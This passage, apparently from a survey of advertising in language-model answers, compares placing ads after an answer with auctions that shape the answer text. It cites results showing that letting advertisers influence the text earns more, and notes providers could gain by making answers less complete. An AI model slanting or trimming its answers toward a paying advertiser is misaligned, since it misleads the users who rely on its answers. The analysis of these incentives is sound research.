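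Placing the ad after the answer also removes most of the technical problems. The ad's position is fixed and the text is finished before the auction starts, so the platform can sell a single place to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. OpenAI can then keep its promise of answer independence, although the provider can still gain by making answers less complete. The auctions of Xu and colleagues and *Truthful by Omission* fall in between, since they place ads within the answer but do not rewrite it.

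*Token-Level Advertising* comes close to directly comparing two auctions. In one, the original model writes a plain answer and advertisers then compete for the link in a second-price auction. In the other, the auction shapes the text. The first earned 0.29 per question and the second earned 0.83. The winning advertiser valued the result of the second 2.4 times as much, mainly because the answer leaned towards its product. These values come from a prediction model and only nine advertisers, so the real difference could be much smaller. But a provider that believed the estimate would have a strong financial reason to let advertisers influence the answer.
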